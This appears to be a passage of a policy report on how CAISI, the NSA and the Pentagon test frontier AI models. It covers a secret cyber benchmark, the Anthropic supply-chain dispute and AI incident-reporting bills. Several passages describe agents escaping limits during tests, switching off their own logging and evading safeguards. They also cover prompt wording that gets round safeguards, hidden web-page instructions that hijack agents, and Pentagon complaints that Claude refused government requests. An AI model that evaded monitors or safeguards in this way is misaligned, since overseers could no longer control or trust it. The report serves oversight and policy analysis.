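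The agency might therefore do better to recruit people who have left. Zacharias said the order affected "maybe 250" testers, including contractors, and described them as the best in the field. Bill Streilein, CDAO's first chief technology officer, is back at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, one of the research centers that Liu suggested as outside assessors of frontier models. Hiring people like these wouldn't take anyone away from a weapons program, and the agency would control their time. The obstacle is money, because if an experienced tester costs $250,000 a year with overheads, ten would use up a quarter of CAISI's $10 million budget.

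## Defense evaluators already testing commercial frontier models

The agency with the power station might talk to the defense staff who already examine commercial models before it pays for ten experienced testers. These staff work under two arrangements, one led by CAISI, which draws on experts from across the government, and one led by the NSA, which centers on a secret test of how well models can hack. Developers take part voluntarily in both, and outsiders can find out little about what the defense staff do in either.

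### CAISI and its taskforce

CAISI convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, whose members help it test AI models. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, set up the taskforce in November 2024 with CDAO and the NSA among its first members. The Energy Department and its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health also joined. A CAISI tester can therefore ask an NSA hacker whether a model's attack would work on a real network, or a laboratory chemist whether its recipe would produce a poison.

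How often that happens is unclear. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators from across the government "may participate" in CAISI's evaluations and regularly provide feedback through the taskforce. An NSA officer could fit that description by attacking a model for a month or by commenting on a draft report. (NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, published this in May 2026 without listing the taskforce's current members.)

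The announcement also covered new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which it had since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after their release and do research with the companies. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. If all of these followed the first agreements, CAISI averaged about two a month, which is fast for an office with $10 million a year. But the evaluations could range from two-day checks to two-month studies.

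Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. If a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks but its safeguards block half of all requests at random, testers who have only the public version will see it solve about 30. An attacker who later gets around the safeguards will have a model that solves 60. Testers need the unprotected version to measure what the model can do, and the public version to measure how well the safeguards work.

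The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so an NSA tester could try a model on intrusion techniques that she couldn't describe to an uncleared colleague. NIST doesn't say whether CAISI has run such a test.

CAISI's position inside the government is weaker than its agreements suggest. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the White House removed the center's new leader, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started in April. In May the Commerce Department took down part of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.

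### One evaluation from access to result

CAISI (2026) published a fairly full account of how it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026. DeepSeek had released the model's weights, so CAISI could run the model on cloud computers without the company's help. It used the settings DeepSeek recommended and began by repeating one of DeepSeek's own tests, a set of hard science questions. The scores matched, which made it unlikely that a setup mistake would explain a poor result later.

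CAISI then ran nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed to the set in advance, so it couldn't drop a test because the result was inconvenient. Two of the nine used questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training. One of these was PortBench, a private test written by CAISI in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. The hacking test had 285 difficult puzzles from a platform that Arizona State University developed.

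To combine the scores, CAISI adapted a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. This lets testers compare models fairly even if some models missed some tasks.

On the published scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solved half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

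CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. The model did worse on tests that DeepSeek had left out of its report. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on a public set of programming problems, but by 34 points on PortBench. DeepSeek may have trained the model on material like the public problems, or PortBench may separate strong models better. A company that picks its own tests can make a model look months more advanced than it is. On the hacking puzzles, DeepSeek V4 scored 32 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only some of the puzzles.

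CAISI's account doesn't mention defense staff. They may have advised through the taskforce, but nothing in the published method required a security clearance or a military facility, so a civilian agency with good engineers could have done the same work.

Defense staff are also missing from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which concerns another Chinese model. The testers compared Kimi K3 with closed American models whose safeguards were off. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it finished in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

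### How agencies can lend people and tools

CAISI could borrow an NSA tester for, say, six months through a detail, in which one federal agency lends an employee to another. The tester would take daily direction from CAISI but keep her NSA job and pay. CAISI would usually have to reimburse the NSA for her salary, because otherwise CAISI would be using money that Congress gave to the NSA. Exceptions include work that also serves the lending agency's own purposes, and testing models for cyber risks might qualify. Since she would return to the NSA afterwards, she might hesitate to criticize a model that her colleagues there depend on.

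CAISI could instead buy finished work from another agency. The Economy Act lets one agency buy services from another at cost if it has the money, if the purchase is in the government's interest, and if a private company couldn't do the job as conveniently or cheaply. For example, CAISI could ask the NSA to inspect a test network and let the NSA choose the inspectors. If an inspector costs $250,000 a year, two would cost about $38,000 for four weeks, less than half a percent of CAISI's budget. It is harder to judge whether the NSA has inspectors to spare, because the size of its staff is secret.

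Federally funded research centers can also work for agencies that don't sponsor them if the sponsor agrees and the work fits the center's purpose. The Pentagon could therefore refuse to let Lincoln Laboratory test a model for CAISI. But NIST sponsors its own cybersecurity center, which MITRE runs, and the Energy Department sponsors most of the national laboratories. These centers could give CAISI cleared specialists without the Pentagon's permission.

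CAISI doesn't need an agreement to use tools the Pentagon has released. Anyone can download DARPA's attack software or CDAO's free testing tools, and CAISI doesn't have to tell the Pentagon what it does with them.

NIST describes a memorandum under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate models for USAi, a federal AI platform. No similar public document appears to cover Pentagon staff working for CAISI. The TRAINS Taskforce may make such an agreement unnecessary for occasional advice, but an agency planning a month of joint testing would want the terms in writing, including who may publish the findings.

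### The NSA's secret benchmark

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The text published by the White House leaves that determination to the NSA's director, who consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other Pentagon officials.

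The wording is slightly ambiguous. On a literal reading, the director determines where the threshold lies. DiMolfetta and other journalists take the wording to mean that the director also decides which models have crossed it. Their reading is more practical because someone has to make that decision.

CAISI has a small role. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, when they design the process, but Commerce isn't among those the director consults about the determination. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also doesn't include Commerce among the agencies responsible for the benchmark and the accompanying framework. CAISI may still contribute through the taskforce or NIST's director, but it has no guaranteed role in judging frontier models, even though it is the civilian office with the most published experience of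 testing them.

Under the framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered. It may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer may help choose those partners, who would use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer only three. The period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. For example, a company might give the NSA a model on April 1, give it to trusted partners on May 1 and release it publicly on June 1. If the power company were a partner, it would have a month to use the model to look for holes in its own network before criminals could do the same. The order separately directs CISA to help local utilities, rural hospitals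 and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. For the agency with the power station, this help for defenders might be as useful as the test.

Developers can decline all of it, since this part of the order doesn't authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Even if the NSA concluded that a model could shut down a regional power grid, the order wouldn't let the agency delay the model's release.

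The classification itself is not voluntary, however. The NSA can test a model that is already on sale without asking the developer, and the agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected to this in remarks quoted by Breaking Defense (2026): "The NSA makes that call through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest." A company couldn't easily contest it in court either, since the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. The label has few formal consequences for now, but it would matter much more if Congress or a regulator attached duties to it.

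There is a good argument for giving intelligence agencies a large role in this, because they know how foreign governments break into networks and can test a model against defenses that resemble the real ones. A month before the order, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for them to lack early access to models that could be used for hacking. Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that he also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role.

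### "All the models"

A national security memorandum, also from June, covers the government's own use of AI. DiMolfetta reports that it instructs defense and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. It also encourages the agencies to buy from several companies to avoid depending on one. War on the Rocks noted that the memorandum provided no office or money for its provisions on assurance.

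An agency that buys from many suppliers can reject a bad model more easily because it can switch to another. But its testers have to examine eight companies' models instead of one, and each company may release several versions a year.

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". Access as a customer could be enough. NSA staff might use a model through the company's own service, run it on government computers, or use it to test the security of classified networks. None of these requires the company to hand over a model early or switch off its safeguards. Kosiba didn't say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model, and DiMolfetta cautions that Kosiba's remarks didn't establish that the pre-release program was fully running.

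"All" also had a large exception. That month the White House told developers that the program would not include open-weight models. Early testing matters most for these models, because a developer can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied. The White House may have reasoned that Chinese developers wouldn't volunteer and that the NSA can download their models after release. Both points are true, but an American developer of open models could hand one over 30 days early as easily as OpenAI could. The exception also covers capable models such as Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from its one success on The Last Ones that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own.

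### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal AI policy. According to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), the other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary whose office includes CDAO. Two of the four leaders come from intelligence and defense, and none from the Commerce Department.

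The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due in early February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* describes the force's charter, under which it will also review how the government learns of AI-related breaches and recommend improvements "under existing authorities". Given that wording, the force is unlikely to propose compulsory testing.

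So far the visible work of the administration's AI task force concerns companies' promises about themselves. In September six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, volunteering to adopt internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On December 3 members of the task force met the companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of December and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31, 2027. Because each company can replace the auditor it hires, these audits can't substitute for a public examiner. There is no sign that the task force has changed the NSA's role under the June order or CAISI's agreements.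 Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, didn't sign the accord.

On October 16, CAISI and the NSA joined CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break out of their limits during training or testing. The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center was one of the authors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. It is apparently the renamed AI Security Center, whose work on protecting AI systems the NSA's director praised in 2024 (quoted in Clark, 2024, *AI Security Center keeps DOD at cusp of rapidly emerging technology*).

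Any civilian test laboratory could follow this advice. Testers should use computers they can discard after one run, allow connections only to approved addresses, and plant "canaries", which are bait files or passwords that set off an alarm when an agent touches them. They should also attack their own monitoring before relying on it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies are asked to share details of incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA.

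The definition of an incident covers only "uninstructed" actions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions. If an agent breaks into a hospital's systems because a doctored web page told it to, the company would treat this as an ordinary cyberattack. The distinction is sensible, but investigators may need weeks to determine whether hidden instructions caused an action.

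The practices are the clearest public example of defense expertise reaching civilian testers. The NSA could publish them because they contain no secrets about particular models or networks.

### What needs to be secret

The White House said it finished its framework for testing AI models by the August deadline but wouldn't disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed selected companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported that only participating companies would get the details. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

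Officials have said little in public to defend the benchmark's secrecy, but the case for it is easy to make. A good hacking test may include unpatched flaws or methods that the NSA has watched a foreign service use. Publishing the test would teach criminals those methods and show the foreign service that it was being watched. Developers might also train their models on the questions, which would make a high score less meaningful. Disclosing the threshold would create a milder version of this problem, because a company could adjust a model to score just below it.

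In Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, AI policy specialist Merve Hickok criticizes the arrangement for what she calls a "classified yardstick". The NSA's director makes the final decision on a model using a standard the public can't see, while companies help design the framework that will apply to them.

Outsiders have reason to check the benchmark because chance can give one company's model the "covered" label and deny it to an equally capable competitor's. If a benchmark has 100 tasks and a model needs 60 successes to be covered, two models that each have a 60 percent chance on every task will land on opposite sides of the line about half the time. A longer test would narrow the range of models for which this can happen, and repeated runs would reveal it, but outsiders don't know whether the NSA uses either. They also can't find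 broken tasks. AISI published the configuration error in its hardest cyber range, so readers could allow for it, but a similar error in a classified benchmark might last for years.

Keeping the framework secret is harder to justify than keeping the benchmark secret. The framework is expected to cover confidentiality, intellectual property, protection against insiders and access for trusted partners. Publishing most of that would help criminals very little and other companies a good deal. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that a company outside the briefings would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports critics' fear that the government is quietly choosing who gets a head start. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complains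 that the public won't learn what criteria evaluators use or who the trusted partners are. The critics therefore include people who want less regulation as well as people who want more.

CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 shows that evaluators can publish a lot about a test while keeping its questions private. PortBench is secret, but CAISI published the scores, the computing budgets, the statistical method and the reasons for leaving some results out. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST also started a program in July that tests models on "sequestered" data, meaning questions that developers can't see in advance. A classified cyber benchmark would need more caution than a programming test, since a hostile government might use even a score to decide which model to steal. But the number of tasks and repeated runs and the typical size of the error would be safe to publish.

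Someone with a clearance could check whatever has to stay classified. In October the Federation of American Scientists argued that the country shouldn't accept AI's important outputs on "institutional faith" without evidence it can verify. Liu's proposal to use federally funded research centers as outside assessors under the order fits the NSA's benchmark well. An assessor could rerun the test on the same model, look for broken tasks and report only whether the NSA's conclusion held up. An Energy Department laboratory would be a better choice than a Pentagon-sponsored center, though these laboratories also do some paid work for the Pentagon.

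The operational test directorate offers another precedent, because Congress must also get an unrestricted version of its annual report if the director classifies it. Congress could ask the NSA for a similar unrestricted report on how many models it assessed, how many crossed the threshold and whether the threshold had changed. This information would not reveal how to attack a power station, and it would let legislators notice if the NSA had labeled every model from one company and none from another.

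The secrecy has spread to CAISI. In June administration officials told it to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On June 30 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again as far as possible, arguing that its research helps American developers compete (letter from Sen. Budd's office, 2026). The Kimi K3 assessment came out three weeks later, so the pause had evidently ended or had exceptions, and a Chinese model may have been an easy exception to make. The text of that assessment mentions the strongest American models only as a group, without naming them.

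### After a bad result

CAISI has a better record than the NSA of getting models to test, which would favor it if the agency with the power station could choose only one partner. It has tested dozens of models, including unreleased ones and ones without safeguards, and it can download open models that the NSA's program leaves out. The NSA may have broader access than outsiders know, but they can't verify it.

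The NSA is probably stronger at breaking into defended networks, the skill the agency lacks most. The NSA's benchmark won't help an overseer worried about poisons or medical advice, while CAISI covers several fields. CAISI can ask the NSA for help through the taskforce, so the agency might get both kinds of expertise from CAISI, as long as the NSA actually contributes.

Neither arrangement can stop a release. In June 2026, a White House directive led Anthropic to switch off its new model, Fable 5, but the government used export controls, which are part of neither arrangement. Officials feared that people could word their prompts to get around the model's safeguards. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that this was the first known time the government had told a leading AI company that its models weren't safe for the public (PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security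 directive*).

Anthropic then trained new filters to block the techniques that had caused the alarm. It said that CAISI had stress-tested the filters and that they would block the techniques "99.9%" of the time, CyberScoop reported. The government lifted the controls. CAISI's test may have influenced that decision, but officials haven't published the result or said how much weight they gave it. Even if Anthropic's figure is right, an attacker who keeps trying may still get through.

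The controls also hurt people using the models for defense. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the order affected the NSA, which was using Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same technology. The government first restored access to about 100 selected organizations. Requiring Anthropic to fix the filters before the release would have caused much less disruption, but no civilian or defense evaluator has the power to do that.

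## The Pentagon as both customer and examiner

The NSA helps decide which AI models are dangerous, and in June 2026 it was also one of the customers affected when the government restricted Anthropic's newest models. Much of the Pentagon likewise buys from the companies whose models its staff help examine. A civilian agency that relies on Pentagon evaluators needs to know whether these purchases could influence the evaluations.

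### What the Pentagon buys

In July 2025 CDAO announced contracts with four American developers, including Anthropic. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, and the stated aim was "to accelerate" the Pentagon's adoption of AI, according to the consulting firm ML Strategies (2025). Together the contracts could reach $800 million, 80 times CAISI's annual budget, although the Pentagon doesn't have to spend the full amount.

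GenAI.mil, the chatbot portal, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by May it had 1.3 million users, who had sent tens of millions of prompts. Versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) notes that both had cleared Impact Level 5, a standard for systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. The standard concerns data protection, so a chatbot can meet it and still give bad advice.

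In May 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements covering classified networks with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX, Oracle and Reflection. It left out Anthropic, which had been the first frontier developer to put its models on such networks.

### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September 2025, as they negotiated over adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in a court petition, summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive,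 Dario Amodei, argued that current models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also accepted that the military makes operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either use, WFMD reported. If that's right, the two sides were mostly arguing about who sets the limits. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, described the dispute that way in an April post quoted by MeriTalk, saying that operational control belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company".

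Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the undersecretary whose office includes CDAO, as saying on CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those terms would make Claude useless to many defense contractors, but they are much more restrictive than the two exceptions in the petition. Michael may have meant Anthropic's standard terms or those from an earlier stage of the talks.

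The Pentagon also had a practical complaint. According to PJ Media's opinion article *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted material about violence. An analyst who must quickly judge whether an intercepted threat is serious can't use a model that refuses to read it. Anthropic developed a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work, but kept the two restrictions.

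On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On March 3, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon then gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defense work, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts. The law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon could instead have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels. The military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks failed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker.

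### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on August 27. The statute behind it concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that enforcing contract terms in good faith doesn't qualify. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". Lin also found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment because it wanted to make a public example of the company.

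The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. The second statute covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

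For now, the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude for defense work, but other agencies can. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. As of early December 2026, the court doesn't appear to have announced a decision on the rehearing request.

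### Would a customer judge fairly?

Even an honest customer can reach a different verdict from an overseer who has the same evidence. Suppose testers think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a serious flaw. The Pentagon would gain 10 points from using a sound model and lose 40 from using a flawed one. Its expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 points, so it should use the model. An overseer also counts the harm a flawed model could do to hospitals, utilities and everyone else, and puts the total loss at 490. Her expected result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 490 = −40 points. The Pentagon would accept any chance of a flaw below 20 percent, while she would accept only a chance below 2 percent. A civilian agency can therefore use the Pentagon's estimate of the risk, but should decide for itself whether that risk is acceptable.

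The estimate could also be wrong if the Pentagon's interests influence its testers. They might rush because the department wants the model soon, and there is plenty of evidence of that pressure. The January 2026 strategy that set the 30-day deployment rule also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). In August an official told Vincent that the department was moving "at wartime speed". But there is no public case of a Pentagon tester changing a finding to meet a deadline.

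Testers might also hesitate to fault a supplier that their colleagues depend on, though the evidence for this is weaker. CDAO kept the names of the models in its medical exercise secret after the exercise ended, which, whatever its reason, spared the companies embarrassment. Staff also move between the Pentagon and AI companies. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary, now leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Her move is legitimate and is not evidence of bias in any test, but an evaluator who hopes for a similar job has a reason to be lenient.

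The Claude dispute is evidence against such reluctance, since the Pentagon publicly condemned the only frontier developer then approved for its most highly classified networks. With eight suppliers, it is free to criticize any one of them. But it complained that Claude refused too much, whereas civilian overseers more often worry that a model refuses too little. For example, an intelligence analyst may want a model to explain how an intercepted bomb design works, while an overseer wants to be sure the public version won't. A Pentagon test that counted every refusal as a failure would give the safer model the lower score.

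The third suspicion is that the Pentagon might use its evaluations to put pressure on a company it is in a dispute with. Lin's ruling is the best evidence that the Pentagon would punish a supplier for speaking out, but the D.C. Circuit concluded that the company was excluded because it refused contract terms. OpenAI says its own contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, which sounds much like what Anthropic wanted. The Pentagon may have treated the two companies differently, or the wording of OpenAI's contracts may leave more of the decisions to the military.

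Neither court was reviewing a safety test, and there is no evidence that the dispute has affected one. The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after Hegseth's declaration, so some cooperation survived. Still, the same official can be involved in both the dispute and the assessment of a model's risks. In June, Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Michael, who publicly defends the ban, had also named Mythos as an example of the "cyber weapons" that worried him. If the NSA labeled an Anthropic model dangerous under its secret benchmark, outsiders could not rule out the dispute as a reason.

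### What a buyer can demand

A developer can refuse CAISI's request for its incident logs, but the Pentagon can make the logs a condition of payment. Congress has already used this power in section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, which requires the Pentagon to write security rules for AI contractors. The rules must cover insider threats, attacks on training data and tampering, and the Pentagon must add them to its purchasing regulations or take similar action. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon must also weigh the rules against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and they doubt it will give security enough priority.

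A buyer also sees far more of a model's behavior than a testing laboratory does. If GenAI.mil's users have sent 30 million prompts, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 prompts has happened about 300 times, while a laboratory that tried a few thousand prompts would probably miss it. Users also have reason to complain, because the faults affect them. Anthropic's critics in the Pentagon evidently kept track of Claude's refusals. A harmful answer that looks correct is harder to notice than a refusal, and users who notice one need somewhere to report it.

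The Pentagon's purchasing power has limits, though. Anthropic gave up a contract worth at most $200 million rather than accept the Pentagon's terms, and in November it went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Being excluded from contractors' defense work probably costs Anthropic more than losing the contract, but it still refused the terms. Once the Pentagon stops buying from a developer, it also loses the right to make demands as a customer.

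### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed using the Pentagon's contracts to make AI companies report on themselves. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

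These companies would have to describe their security measures and who has access to the models' weights and training. They would also have to report sabotage, thefts and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards, acted without a prompt or did something else "concerning". At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that everything they had submitted was still accurate and complete.

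Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. A company must report a national security incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it. If it discovers at noon on March 1 that someone has copied its model's weights, the report is due by noon on March 4. The company has seven days to report worrying behavior or a vulnerability, but that period starts only when it discovers that the problem is material, meaning important enough to matter. If its engineers notice on March 1 that an agent has switched off its own logging, and the company takes three weeks to decide that the problem is material, the report isn't due until March 29. This gives a company that would rather not report an incentive to investigate slowly.

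Neither deadline helps if nobody notices the problem, and the breaches during Anthropic's cyber tests went unnoticed for months. The 90-day certification might help a little, because someone at the company would have to check the records before signing.

The bill would not cover developers that don't sell to the Pentagon, including the Chinese companies whose open models anyone can download. It would also exclude most small contractors, even one that built a dangerous model, and might exclude a developer whose models reach the Pentagon through another company's cloud service. Anthropic's coverage would depend on whether its 2025 contract still counted. Coverage would also depend on the exact meaning of "worth", because a contract with a $200 million ceiling might bring in only $20 million in its first year.

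The bill as described would give the Pentagon a legal right to information that companies share with CAISI only voluntarily. The reports would go to the Pentagon, and the bill's stated purpose is to protect the Pentagon's own systems, missions, personnel and supply chains. Unless Congress also gave civilian agencies a right to see the reports, CAISI would have to ask for them, and the agency with the power station might never learn that a model it was about to test had already evaded its safeguards elsewhere.

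### The defense act for fiscal 2027

There is no public sign of a standalone vote on the bill, but it may become law as part of the annual defense authorization act. That act passes nearly every year, so sponsors of smaller measures often try to attach them to it. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes bipartisan reporting legislation that Banks worked on within the act.

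A House amendment on the same subject is much weaker. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) would have the Pentagon advise AI contractors on insider threats but expressly leaves them free to ignore the advice. It has no $100 million threshold, so it would reach more companies. By July 2028, the secretary would send Congress an unclassified report, which civilian agencies could presumably read.

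The House subcommittee's draft also included section 1501, a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Pentagon. The law firm Wiley explains in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that an incident would include an AI system causing unintended harm, working outside its approved limits or getting materially worse at its job. Soldiers, civilian staff and contractors at any level could make protected reports, which would give GenAI.mil's users the place they need to report faults. Wiley warns that companies might be less willing to share unfinished models with the government if so much could be reported. The draft's protection is also narrow, since it bars the Pentagon from punishing a contractor for a good-faith report "alone".

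The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the act on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate committee approved its own 18 to 9. Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures* reports that the Senate version would require competition in purchases of AI hardware and cloud services and stop contractors from training commercial products on the Pentagon's information.

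The two chambers still have to agree on a text. Senator Tim Kaine said in November that the act and the defense spending bill would "get resolved at the same time", as quoted in Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) considers the prospects of both unusually uncertain, because Democrats are about to take control of Congress and the parties disagree about spending and Iran. No final text appears to be public. If Congress doesn't act before the new Congress begins in January, the bills will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

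### Separating the purchase from the verdict

Suppose Pentagon testers discover, on day 25 of the 30 allowed for deployment, that a supplier's model can help amateurs break into the replica power station. Several safeguards could keep the purchase from affecting how the finding is handled.

The Pentagon could have the testers report to someone outside the purchasing office, with a legal right to inform Congress, as it does for major weapons. Their findings would then reach Congress even if the buyers disliked them. This arrangement wouldn't stop a defense secretary from cutting the testers' staff, as Hegseth did in 2025.

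CDAO hid the models' names from the testers in its medical exercise. Doing so is cheaper, but experienced testers may recognize a model by its style, and it does not address the deadline. For a company that the Pentagon is fighting in court, a better precaution would be for CAISI or an Energy Department laboratory to repeat the test. Repeating a test takes time and requires the developer's cooperation, so it makes more sense for a few disputed results than for every model.

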